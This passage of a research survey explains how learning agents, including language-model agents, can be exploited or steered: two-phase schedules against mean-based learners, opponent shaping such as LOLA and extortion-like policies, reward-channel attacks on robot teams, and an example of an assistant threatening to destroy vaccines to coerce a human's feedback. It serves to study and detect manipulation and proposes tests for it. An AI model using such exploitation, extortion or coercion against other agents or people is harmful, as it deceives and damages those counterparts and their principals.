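Exponential weights and several other popular algorithms are what Deng and colleagues call mean-based, which means they almost never play an action whose running total is clearly below the highest. More precisely, if an action's total is more than $\gamma T$ below another's, the algorithm plays that action with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

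The original proof uses a game designed to exploit this. The optimizer chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first. The 0.1 replaces a small number in the proof that shrinks with $\gamma$.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The only good outcome for the optimizer is Bottom with Right, but it can't benefit from that outcome with a fixed strategy. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

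Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and a simplified learner always plays the action with the highest running total. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the other 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner has just been playing | Optimizer's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
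| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

During the first 500 rounds, the learner gets a small payoff from Left and would have lost much more by playing Mid. The optimizer earns nothing in these rounds, but Mid's total falls to -500. When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Mid immediately becomes the learner's best action, but the learner stays with Left for another 50 rounds, until Left's lead is gone. It then moves to Right, because Mid is still 450 behind. Mid gains one point per round and catches up just as the game ends, so the optimizer collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds. The optimizer averages 0.9 per round against a Stackelberg value of 0, and this average approaches 1 as the learner's small payoff from Left shrinks.

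The learner's regret is zero, even though it played the wrong action for half of the game. It earned 50 in the first phase, lost 50 after the switch, and then earned nothing, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450. Its swap regret, however, is 450, because Mid would have earned it 1 in every round it played Right.

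The optimizer can do this without watching the learner. The same schedule works against every mean-based algorithm, and the rounds in which a real algorithm departs from the simplified path become a negligible share of all rounds as the game gets longer.

A learner that weighs old payoffs as heavily as new ones can be exploited, but shortening its memory does not always prevent this. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a learner that has low regret on every stretch of rounds and can still be exploited in a game with three actions for each player. The optimizer changes its action whenever the learner has fully committed to one, and earns 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

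### What protects a learner

Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer facing a learner with low swap regret can earn at most $VT+o(T)$. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the worked example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds, and the optimizer played Bottom in all of them. The learner would have gained by playing Mid instead in those rounds. Low swap regret rules out such gains except in a vanishing share of rounds. So in nearly every group, the learner's action is a best response to the optimizer's average play in that group. $V$ is defined as the most the optimizer can earn on average when the learner best-responds, so the optimizer cannot average more than $V$ in any of those groups or in the game as a whole.

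If the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret is enough to prevent exploitation. Besides leaving its actions unchanged, the learner could apply only three substitution rules: always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them equals the sum of the gains from the other two rules, so low ordinary regret implies low swap regret. This applies to the trading table above, where the buyer has two bids. Low ordinary regret is also enough in constant-sum games, where the payoffs always add up to the same number, because the optimizer cannot gain any payoff that the learner secures for itself.

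Low swap regret is also necessary to rule out exploitation in every game. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm can suffer swap regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs, then there is a game in which an optimizer earns $VT+R/2$ against it. They tailored the game to the algorithm's weak point and gave the optimizer $2^N$ actions if the learner has $N$, so a learner with high swap regret may not be exploitable in the particular game it was built for.

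Algorithms with low swap regret have existed for decades. Blum and Mansour's method turns any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret by running a separate copy for each action and combining the copies' outputs. The bound on swap regret is of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, compared with $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for ordinary regret, so with 100 actions it is about ten times as large.

### What the optimizer has to know

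The two-phase schedule depends on the optimizer knowing the learner's payoffs, the kind of algorithm it uses and the length of the game. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) shows that an optimizer that doesn't know the payoffs cannot steer the learner even to the Stackelberg outcome if it knows only that the learner has no regret. It can work out the payoffs if it knows more about the algorithm, such as that the learner uses a particular gradient method with known step sizes.

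The length of the game matters because the deficit in Mid's total runs out. After round 1,000, the learner in the example would switch to Mid, and the optimizer would lose 2 in each further round of Bottom. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for an employer that sets a learning worker's pay. If the employer knows only a range of possible end dates, it can still guarantee some advantage over a fixed contract, but the guaranteed advantage shrinks as the range widens.

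The best plan can also be hard to compute. Because a mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on its running totals, Deng and colleagues described planning as steering those totals along the most profitable path. They left open how to compute that path. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) reviews the cases with efficient methods, such as games in which each player has two actions and the learner uses multiplicative weights. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), optimizing the whole course of play against a given learner can be computationally hard, although the Stackelberg value is easy to compute.

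These hardness results give a learner limited protection. They apply to finding the best plan in the worst case, but a simple plan that earns somewhat more than $V$ may be enough for an optimizer. Agents trained to shape others could also find such a plan by trial and error.

### Hidden information and long games

The theorems above assume that the learner faces the same choice in every round. In a Bayesian game, the learner gets private information before choosing. For example, a buyer's agent might learn each morning how much its firm needs the good, while the seller does not. Mansour and colleagues found simple games in which an optimizer beats its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round, even when the learner runs a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each possible situation.

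Mansour and colleagues proposed a stronger condition, low polytope swap regret, which considers swaps between complete plans, each with one action for every situation. This condition is sufficient for protection, while a weaker one, low linear swap regret, is necessary but not sufficient. Fikioris and colleagues credit a 2025 paper with an exact characterisation, which uses a measure called profile swap regret. Mansour and colleagues' method needs much more computation as the number of situations grows, because $N$ actions and $C$ situations give $N^C$ complete plans. With three bids and ten situations, there are already 59,049.

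Extensive-form games, in which each round contains a sequence of moves, have the same problem, because a strategy must specify an action at every point the game might reach. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that reduces swap regret to $\varepsilon$ per round after about $(\log N)^{1/\varepsilon}$ rounds. Here $N$ is the number of complete strategies, and the estimate omits smaller factors in the exponent. Halving $\varepsilon$ roughly squares the number of rounds. A guarantee that takes this long to apply may be of little use to a negotiating agent that meets each counterpart a few dozen times.

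### Several learners

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace whose owner plans against many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. The paper calls the sellers' algorithms jointly non-manipulable if the owner gains nothing in the long run by varying its strategy over time, whatever the owner's payoffs are. Low swap regret for each seller does not ensure this. If the sellers could share random numbers that the owner didn't see, they could act as a single learner and the two-player theory would apply. But competing sellers may not trust each other, and regulators often restrict what they can tell each other.

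Some algorithms protect the sellers jointly without shared randomness, if every seller follows the scheme. In every round, the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently in general.

Collina and colleagues also proved that no method for all games can avoid this difficulty. Their proof has two learners play any two-player game and adds an optimizer that sees each learner's current probabilities and can place bets. Each bet names one learner and one alternative action, and pays whatever that learner would have gained by switching to it. The optimizer can also abstain and earn 0. Some bet pays unless the learners are at an equilibrium, where neither can gain by switching. Learners that reliably hold the optimizer's earnings close to 0 must therefore spend many rounds near an equilibrium. A fast method of protection that worked in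 all games would therefore also quickly find approximate equilibria in any two-player game, which most computer scientists believe no method can do. Particular markets may still have easier solutions, and earlier researchers found some for repeated auctions of a single item.

### Budgets

Many bidding agents have a fixed amount to spend over a whole campaign. Fikioris and colleagues note that no learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every sequence of payoffs, because it must decide whether to spend now or save without knowing what comes later. For the same reason, it cannot guarantee low swap regret. An optimizer with its own budget may gain by spending heavily for part of the game and sparingly for the rest, so the benchmark changes to a budgeted Stackelberg value that allows the optimizer two phases.

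They constructed an efficient learner that never exceeds its budget and limits every optimizer to this value, apart from an error that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. The learner forecasts what it will face and plays its best response within the budget. It corrects its forecasts so that they match the average outcome across the rounds in which it gave each response. Without budgets, this accuracy would also ensure low regret, but with budgets, a learner might misjudge the cost of a good action in both directions, never try it, and still have forecasts that look accurate on average. The learner therefore needs a separate correction for errors in cost to also earn well against an opponent whose strategy stays the same for long stretches.

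### Strengths and weaknesses of the definition

An experimenter with the payoff table can apply this definition by computing $V$, letting a planner play against the learner, and reporting the difference. This doesn't require deciding what an agent believes or intends. Developers can also use the definition to identify which property to build in.

Its main weakness is that it ignores all exploitation up to the Stackelberg value, which can be very high. If the buyer in the trading case can bid any price up to 120, the seller's Stackelberg value is 40, the entire gain from trade, or just below it. The seller could take almost all of that gain without manipulating the buyer in this sense.

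In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan give another example, in which two people let no-regret agents play for them. One of them would earn 2 per round if both reported their payoffs truthfully to their own agents. That person can raise this to 3 by overstating one payoff to their own agent, and to almost 3.5 by overstating it more and more. The false report makes the agent behave like a Stackelberg leader, and the other agent adapts to it. Kolumbus and Nisan call this manipulation, but the person earns no more than the Stackelberg value.

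The definition also covers cases in which the learner benefits. Guruganesh and colleagues studied an employer whose worker is a mean-based learner and receives a share of the proceeds from each success. The employer's best plan is to pay a constant share for a while and then nothing. In one of their examples, this plan raises the employer's earnings from 1/3 to 5/12 per round and leaves the worker with roughly nothing. But they proved that both sides do better than under the employer's best fixed contract in a substantial set of contract problems.

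A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the employer, and the worker can choose among four levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.21 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.51 | 1 |

The best fixed contract pays the worker a share of 0.1, just enough to make low effort worthwhile. Over 1,000 rounds, the employer earns 270 and the worker earns nothing. The employer can earn more by paying a share of a little over 0.75 for 800 rounds, so that the worker learns to choose high effort, and then paying nothing. In the paid rounds, the worker earns about 192 and the employer about 200. After the pay stops, the worker's running total for medium effort stays the highest until the end, so it works the last 200 rounds unpaid. The worker loses 42 in those rounds, and the employer earns another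 120. This more than makes up for the higher pay at the start, so the employer ends with 320 and the worker with 150.

A worker with low swap regret would have stopped working soon after the pay stopped. Knowing this, the employer would have had no reason to offer more than 0.1. Being manipulable helps this worker, but in some repeated auctions it lets a seller take the full value of the goods from a bidder that uses a mean-based algorithm.

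Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, gave a way to choose between algorithms when the optimizer's payoffs are unknown. They showed that no algorithm does at least as well as a low-swap-regret algorithm against every possible optimizer and clearly better against some. Multiplicative weights lacks this property in some games. However, many algorithms have it, and some of them allow outcomes that low swap regret rules out. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) assumes that the learner knows how likely each type of opponent is, and gives an efficient way to construct the best no-regret algorithm for that case. In effect, the algorithm offers each type of opponent a pattern of play and switches to low-swap-regret play if the opponent departs from it.

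Low swap regret is thus a sound default for a learner that knows nothing about its opponent. The optimizer's gain above $V$ measures how far it exploited the learning process in a particular interaction, and evaluations must also report the learner's own payoff.

### Do language-model agents have low swap regret?

Researchers have measured ordinary regret in language models, but whether today's agents have low swap regret is an open question. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models choose repeatedly among a few actions and told them after each round how every action would have done. Regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in many sequences and in repeated games between models, but not for GPT-4 in some simple cases. The researchers declined to say whether the models of the time were no-regret learners, and those models are now several generations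 old.

When an agent has only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, so these measurements are direct evidence of how manipulable it is. With three or more actions, they could wrongly suggest that an agent is hard to manipulate. Park and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions about the human decisions in its training data, a model would behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, a standard no-regret algorithm. Deng and colleagues classify that algorithm as mean-based. A model that behaved this way would therefore have low regret and still be exploitable by the two-phase schedule. Real models may behave differently, since a capable one might detect a change in the other player's behaviour and respond to it.

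Developers could also train for the stronger property. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proposes a training objective based on swap regret and proves that optimizing it leads a very small network to reproduce Blum and Mansour's algorithm. The network has one layer of attention, the component that lets language models relate parts of their input to each other. The proof does not cover full-sized models, which receive offers and arguments in words as well as tables of past payoffs.

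## How can one agent change what another learns?

Deng and colleagues worked out their two-phase schedule by hand, from what they knew about the learner's algorithm. In opponent shaping, researchers instead train one agent, the shaper, to find ways of steering what another agent, the target, learns. This research began as an attempt to make selfish learners cooperate, because ordinary ones do badly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

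### Why two naive learners defect

In that game, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, whatever the other player does. A simplified version needs only one adjustable number per agent. Agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $r$ if agent 2 cooperated in the round before, and otherwise defects, so $r$ measures how reliably it returns a favour. Over a long game without discounting, the average payoffs are

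$$V^1=-2-rq+2q,\qquad V^2=-2-q+2rq.$$

Suppose both agents are naive learners that start at $r=0.2$ and $q=0.3$. Agent 1 does better by lowering $r$, because returning favours lowers its score and it treats $q$ as fixed. Agent 2 does better by lowering $q$, because each favour lowers its score by 1 and brings back only $2r=0.4$ on average. Soon agent 2 never cooperates, agent 1 has no favours to return, and both score −2.

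Foerster and colleagues found the same with the full five-probability policies. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round.

### LOLA: looking one step ahead

Their remedy was LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA agent doesn't maximise its return against the other agent's present policy. It maximises the return it would get after the other agent has taken one more naive learning step, and it takes into account that its own policy affects that step. The update is

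$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2 .$$

The first term after $\theta^1$ is the ordinary naive step. The second does the shaping and has three ingredients:

- $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ is how much agent 1 would gain from each small change in agent 2's policy.
- $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ is how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.
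- $\eta$ is the size of the learning step that agent 1 expects agent 2 to take.

Multiplied together, they push agent 1 towards policies that teach agent 2 to do what is good for agent 1.

In the simplified game, agent 1 gains $2-r=1.8$ for each unit of $q$, and each unit of $r$ adds 2 to the slope that agent 2 follows. With $\eta=0.5$, the shaping term is $0.5\times1.8\times2=1.8$, which outweighs the naive slope of −0.3, so $r$ rises. Once $r$ passes one half, agent 2 does better by cooperating, so $q$ rises too. Eventually agent 1 always reciprocates cooperation, and both agents earn −1. This could not happen in a single round, because agent 1 would have no way to reward agent 2 for cooperating.

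With a smaller $\eta$ of 0.4, the same rule stops at $r=0.75$, a less cooperative outcome. Agent 2 still cooperates all the time, since it gets back 1.5 for every 1 it gives up, but agent 1 cooperates in return only three times in four. Agent 1's payoff is −0.75 and agent 2's is −1.5.

With the full policies, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, and 81% of runs ended in play consistent with tit-for-tat. When only one agent used LOLA, it earned −1.28 and its naive partner earned −1.54. The naive partner would have earned −1.99 against another naive learner, so it gained from being shaped in this case, although less than the LOLA agent did.

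Basic LOLA requires the other agent's exact policy parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from behaviour, in a small grid world called the Coin Game. Each agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Agents with access to each other's parameters collected their own colour about 80% of the time, while agents that had to estimate them did so about 60% of the time.

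LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) also traces LOLA's failures to agents updating in the expectation that their opponent will respond, and restores a term that Foerster and colleagues left out of the update.

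The damage can be severe when two agents each try to shape what the other learns. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), the penalty for a collision was −100 for each driver. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept going straight to teach the other to swerve.

### Training across many of the target's updates

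LOLA looks only one update ahead. Lu and colleagues trained a shaper across 100 updates, which turns the target's learning into a long game of its own. One run in the prisoner's dilemma goes as follows:

1. Both players start with random policies.
2. The shaper, a small neural network, takes both current policies as input and outputs the policy it will play next.
3. The two policies play a whole repeated game, called an episode, and the target takes one naive learning step.
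4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the target has made 100 updates.

The shaper's own weights $\omega$ change between runs so as to raise its total payoff over the whole run:

$$\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t)\Big].$$

It is therefore worthwhile for the shaper to give up reward in episode 5 if this changes the target's behavior in a way that earns the shaper more by episode 50. The method is "model-free" because the shaper needs no formula for how the target learns, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train the shaper. In these small games the shaper still reads the target's policy directly, but in the Coin Game it sees only how the target plays.

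The shaper averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner would have earned more by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2 per round. The shaper first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated reliably. It then switched between plain defection and a policy close to extortion, and the learner updated in steps too small to keep up.

William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced this technical sense of extortion in a 2012 paper. An extorting policy ties the two players' payoffs together so that the extorter always gets the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, while the other player still does best by cooperating. Under the policy with $r=0.75$ above, agent 1's gain is two and a half times agent 2's, whatever agent 2 does. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with a target that could see the shaper's next policy and compute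 the best response to it, the shaper settled on extortion and averaged −0.71.

The same method also produced cooperation. Lu and colleagues first paired shapers with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other shapers. Two shapers trained this way ended up playing close to tit-for-tat and scored −1.01 each.

Foerster and colleagues found no gain from using a higher-order derivative to shape a LOLA agent's learning, but left open whether a wider search could find a way to exploit LOLA. Lu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many candidate networks, to find a shaper that earned −0.73 against a LOLA agent, which earned −2.09. When they instead trained the shaper with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, it only roughly matched the LOLA agent, earning −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. How exploitable LOLA looks therefore depends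 on how hard someone searches for an exploit.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived a cheaper rule. It uses each agent's advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the actions in round $t$ turned out for that agent than it could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely when the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

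$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t .$$

The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far, with recent rounds counting most. $A^2_t$ measures how good the current round is for agent 2, and $\beta$ sets how strongly agent 1 responds. The added term favours actions that help agent 2 if the interaction has gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it has gone badly.

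Suppose $\beta\gamma=0.5$ and an action would leave agent 1 worse off by 1 and agent 2 better off by 2. If agent 1's past sum is +2, the adjusted advantage is $-1+0.5\times2\times2=+1$, so training reinforces the generous action. If the sum is −2, the adjusted advantage is −3, so training discourages it.

This works as shaping on the assumption that agent 2 chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. When agent 2 does something that benefits agent 1, agent 1 can make that behaviour more rewarding by treating agent 2 well afterwards. The rule needs only first derivatives of agent 1's own action probabilities, while LOLA needs second derivatives that involve both agents. Duque and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition on how the policy is built, LOLA's update also amounts to multiplying the two agents' advantages.

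In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the rule played a strategy close to tit-for-tat. In a game about dividing items, ordinary learners claimed as much of every item as they could and did badly against each other. Learners that received the sum of both agents' rewards cooperated, but ordinary learners exploited them. Duque and colleagues' agents cooperated with each other and were not exploited by a player that always claimed the maximum.

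Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning made several open models greedy in three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, although the models tended to cooperate before training. The greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated but punished greedy partners, and a frozen copy resisted exploitation by a naive learner trained against it. Training requires both agents' advantages, so a developer can use the method only with access to both agents' rewards. After training, the agent acts on its own observations alone.

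### Shaping between language models

A shaper without that access can also succeed. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) ran what they believe to be the first experiments on opponent shaping between language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and answered each round with a single token, such as "C" or "D".

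A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds each, played in five parallel games. The target received the rules and the result of the previous round, and updated its weights after every episode. The shaper received the same information plus a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in the trial. It updated its weights only when the trial ended, to raise its total payoff over all five episodes. It had no access to the target's weights.

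The baseline was two naive learners. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran five random seeds (independent training runs) for every game with a shaper, and ten for some of the baselines. After training, each pair played 100 games. In three of the games one player can exploit the other:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0.
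- **Matching pennies:** one player wins a point if the two choices match, and the other wins it if they differ.
- **Chicken:** a player that goes straight while the other swerves gets 3 to the other's 1. Both get 2 if they swerve and −5 if they crash.

The other two games tested cooperation. In the stag hunt, the players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6.

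| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Target | Target's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoff raised | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 | 1 |

The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows the most a player can be sure of earning whatever the other does. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the target ended up cooperating with a partner that almost always defected. The shaper's 3.96 is also above the Stackelberg benchmark for this repeated game, about 3.67, which is what it could have earned by committing to a fixed policy against a target that responds optimally.

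During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the target cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. A likely reason the target kept cooperating is that it had almost stopped defecting, so it rarely found out that defecting would earn it a higher reward.

Shaping worked against targets with different starting habits, but changing the prompt affected the results more. When the prompt gave the payoffs as a table, the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma earned 3.50 and the target 0.53. When the prompt listed the actions in reverse order, the researchers had to add a bonus for exploration, and even then one of the five shapers in the game of chicken never learned to exploit its target.

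Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the extra information alone explained the results. They gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes, and the pair still ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the better-informed player seemed to gain at first, but the advantage reversed when the researchers changed the other player's action labels, so it had come from the agents' starting habits. This control doesn't fully isolate the cause, because the counts restarted with every episode and the informed learner therefore differed from the shaper in both memory and training. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings for each game but left most of the target's at their defaults.

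The cooperative result in the modified prisoner's dilemma depended on the researchers' choice of reward. The shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, so it preferred cooperation and only had to teach it to the target. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but this shifted the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating and the target defecting. The stag hunt is better evidence that a selfish shaper can help, because both players kept their ordinary payoffs. Nine in ten baseline runs ended with both players hunting hare, while the shaper led its partner to hunt stag every time.

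These experiments provide little evidence about how easily one deployed model could shape another. The model was small even for 2025. The agents could not explain, promise or object, and richer communication could make shaping either easier or harder. Most importantly, the target updated its weights after every 20 rounds, using its experience with the shaper. Most deployed models don't learn this way, and the researchers did not test shaping through context or periodic retraining.

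### Changing the reward or the feedback

A shaper in these games changes the target only by how it plays. Some multi-agent systems offer a more direct route, because they let agents pay each other rewards to encourage cooperation. Agent $j$ then learns from

$$r^{j}=r^{j,\text{env}}+\sum_{i\neq j}r^{j}_{\eta^i},$$

where the first term comes from the environment and each term in the sum is an incentive from another agent $i$.

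*PIMbot* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a hostile robot could abuse this channel. The robot can ignore the incentives it receives while still sending its own, so it influences the others without being influenced. It can also send an incentive so large that it outweighs everything else in the recipient's reward. Li and colleagues argue that a large constant incentive stops the recipient from learning. In principle, an incentive that is the same for every action leaves the best action unchanged, but in practice it may obscure the differences in reward that the recipient needs to learn from. They tested the attacks in small games, in a robot simulator and on an embedded computer, and report that the attacks can make a team of robots fail more often.

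Here the attacker changes the target's measure of success. For example, a robot given a large reward for standing idle may collect more reward than ever while leaving its owner's job undone.

Some agents infer their reward from what a human says or does instead of starting with a fixed one. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) point out in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* that one agent can also change the goal of another that learns this way by influencing the human it learns from.

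Their example has two teams, each made up of a human and an AI assistant, that produce two types of vaccine. Each human values the types differently, and only the human knows how. If the human on team $j$ gives weight $\theta_j$ to the first type, the team's reward is

$$R_j=\theta_jN_1+(1-\theta_j)N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers produced. The humans first state which type they prefer. The assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One team's assistant threatens to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human states the preference it wants. The human does best to give in, and the human's own assistant then learns the wrong goal from false feedback. Nobody has interfered with that assistant or its learning method.

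Ward and colleagues propose that assistants assume all the humans want similar things, which they call the Shared Value Prior. An assistant can then also learn about its own human from an honest statement by the other team's human, and a threat would destroy that information. In the example, the assumption is that the two weights differ by at most 1/18. Making 90 of the first type beats making 50 of each only if $90\theta_j>50$, or $\theta_j>5/9$, and making 90 of the second type does so only if $\theta_j<4/9$. If the humans honestly state different preferences, one weight is above 1/2 and the other below it, so both lie between 4/9 and 5/9. Both assistants can then work out that 50 of each is best for everyone.

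Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive to listen fades once an assistant is sure of its goal, and that steering the other human may still be worth more than listening. They also acknowledge that if people's values differ, the assumption is wrong and could cause coordination failures, and that an assistant might interrogate the other human for as much information as possible. The proposal rests on this one worked example, with no trained agents.

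### Is shaping manipulation?

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as "acting to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics". Foerster and colleagues and Duque and colleagues instead present it mainly as a way for self-interested agents to reach cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues allow for both manipulation and cooperation, and link manipulation to seeking a one-sided advantage.

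A shaper's training rewards it for changing the target, which is one argument for calling all shaping manipulation. But a good teacher can have the same incentive, and the target may end up better off, as LOLA's naive partner did.

Knowing the algorithm doesn't settle which of these views is right. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that model-free shapers commonly exploit naive learners when trained against them, but learn to reciprocate when trained against each other. If a definition of manipulation requires harm, the payoffs matter more, and two comparisons are especially useful.

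One comparison is with what the target would have earned from a partner that wasn't shaping it. In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's target gained 0.45 per round on this measure. Lu and colleagues' target lost 0.16, and the language-model target lost 0.90, though its payoffs were on a different scale.

The other comparison is with the payoff the target could have guaranteed itself. A strong bargaining position can push a well-informed target down to that payoff but no lower, because the target could always fall back on its safe strategy. Lu and colleagues' target and the language-model targets in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies all fell below it, so hard bargaining alone can't explain their losses. The target in chicken stayed at its guaranteed payoff, in an equilibrium that pairs of naive learners sometimes reach without any shaping. That outcome looks more like hard bargaining,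 as when the seller in the trading case holds out for 115.

Adding the two agents' payoffs together can hide exploitation. When Lu and colleagues' shaper played the Coin Game against a naive learner, the learner took more coins of its own colour over time. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this as guiding the partner towards socially optimal cooperation. The pair earned about 20 points in total, compared with 8.5 for two naive learners. But the shaper earned 44.26 and the naive learner −24.62, whereas a naive learner earned 4.25 when playing another naive learner.

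In the cases in between, whether the target is better or worse off still depends on the baseline. With $r=0.75$ in the simplified game, the target earns −1.5, which is better than the −2 of mutual defection but worse than the −1 of full cooperation. If an attacker can alter the reward itself, as in the robot study, any comparison has to use the principal's payoff instead of the target's.

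## What evidence would show that one agent manipulated another?

The definitions of manipulation differ on which conditions it must meet, but an experimenter can check most of those conditions by changing one thing and running the agents again. This gives five tests, each of which rules out a different innocent explanation.

### Five tests

| Test | What the experimenter compares | Explanation it excludes |
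|---|---|---|
| Neutral partner | The target's beliefs or actions with the suspected manipulator and with a matched partner that doesn't try to steer it | The target would have changed anyway |
| Source of the gain | The influencer's payoff when the target changes and when it does not | The influencer gained for some other reason |
| Loss | The payoff of the target or its principal and a baseline stated in advance | The influence helped the target |
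| Removed profit | The influencer's behaviour when changing the target pays and when it does not | Habit, accident or side effect |
| Disclosure | The size of the effect when the target knows about the influence and when it does not | Open pressure or a strong bargaining position |

The neutral partner is necessary because a learning agent changes no matter whom it deals with, so comparing its behaviour before and after the interaction is not enough. The neutral partner should have the same facts as the suspected manipulator, send the same number of messages, and match it in everything else except the attempt to steer. If the comparison is with no partner, the experiment will count the effect of any conversation as manipulation. This test is easier with AI targets than with human ones because an experimenter can save a copy of the target and run it with both partners from the same starting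 point.

To find the source of the gain, the experimenter lets the influencer act as before but replaces the target's responses with those the target gave to the neutral partner. If the influencer still earns as much, its gain did not come from changing the target's responses. Everitt and colleagues use the same substitution to define a control incentive.

For the loss test, the experimenter needs the principal's payoff as well as the agent's, and should choose the baseline before seeing the results.

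An experimenter can check for intent by making the outcome worthless to the agent and seeing whether it still manipulates. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test instead brings the outcome about by other means. Removing the agent's gain is often easier to arrange, but it works only if the agent can notice that the gain is gone. An agent that learned to manipulate in training may continue after release even when it no longer gains anything. To test such an agent, the experimenter would have to train a second copy that gains nothing from the outcome and compare the two.

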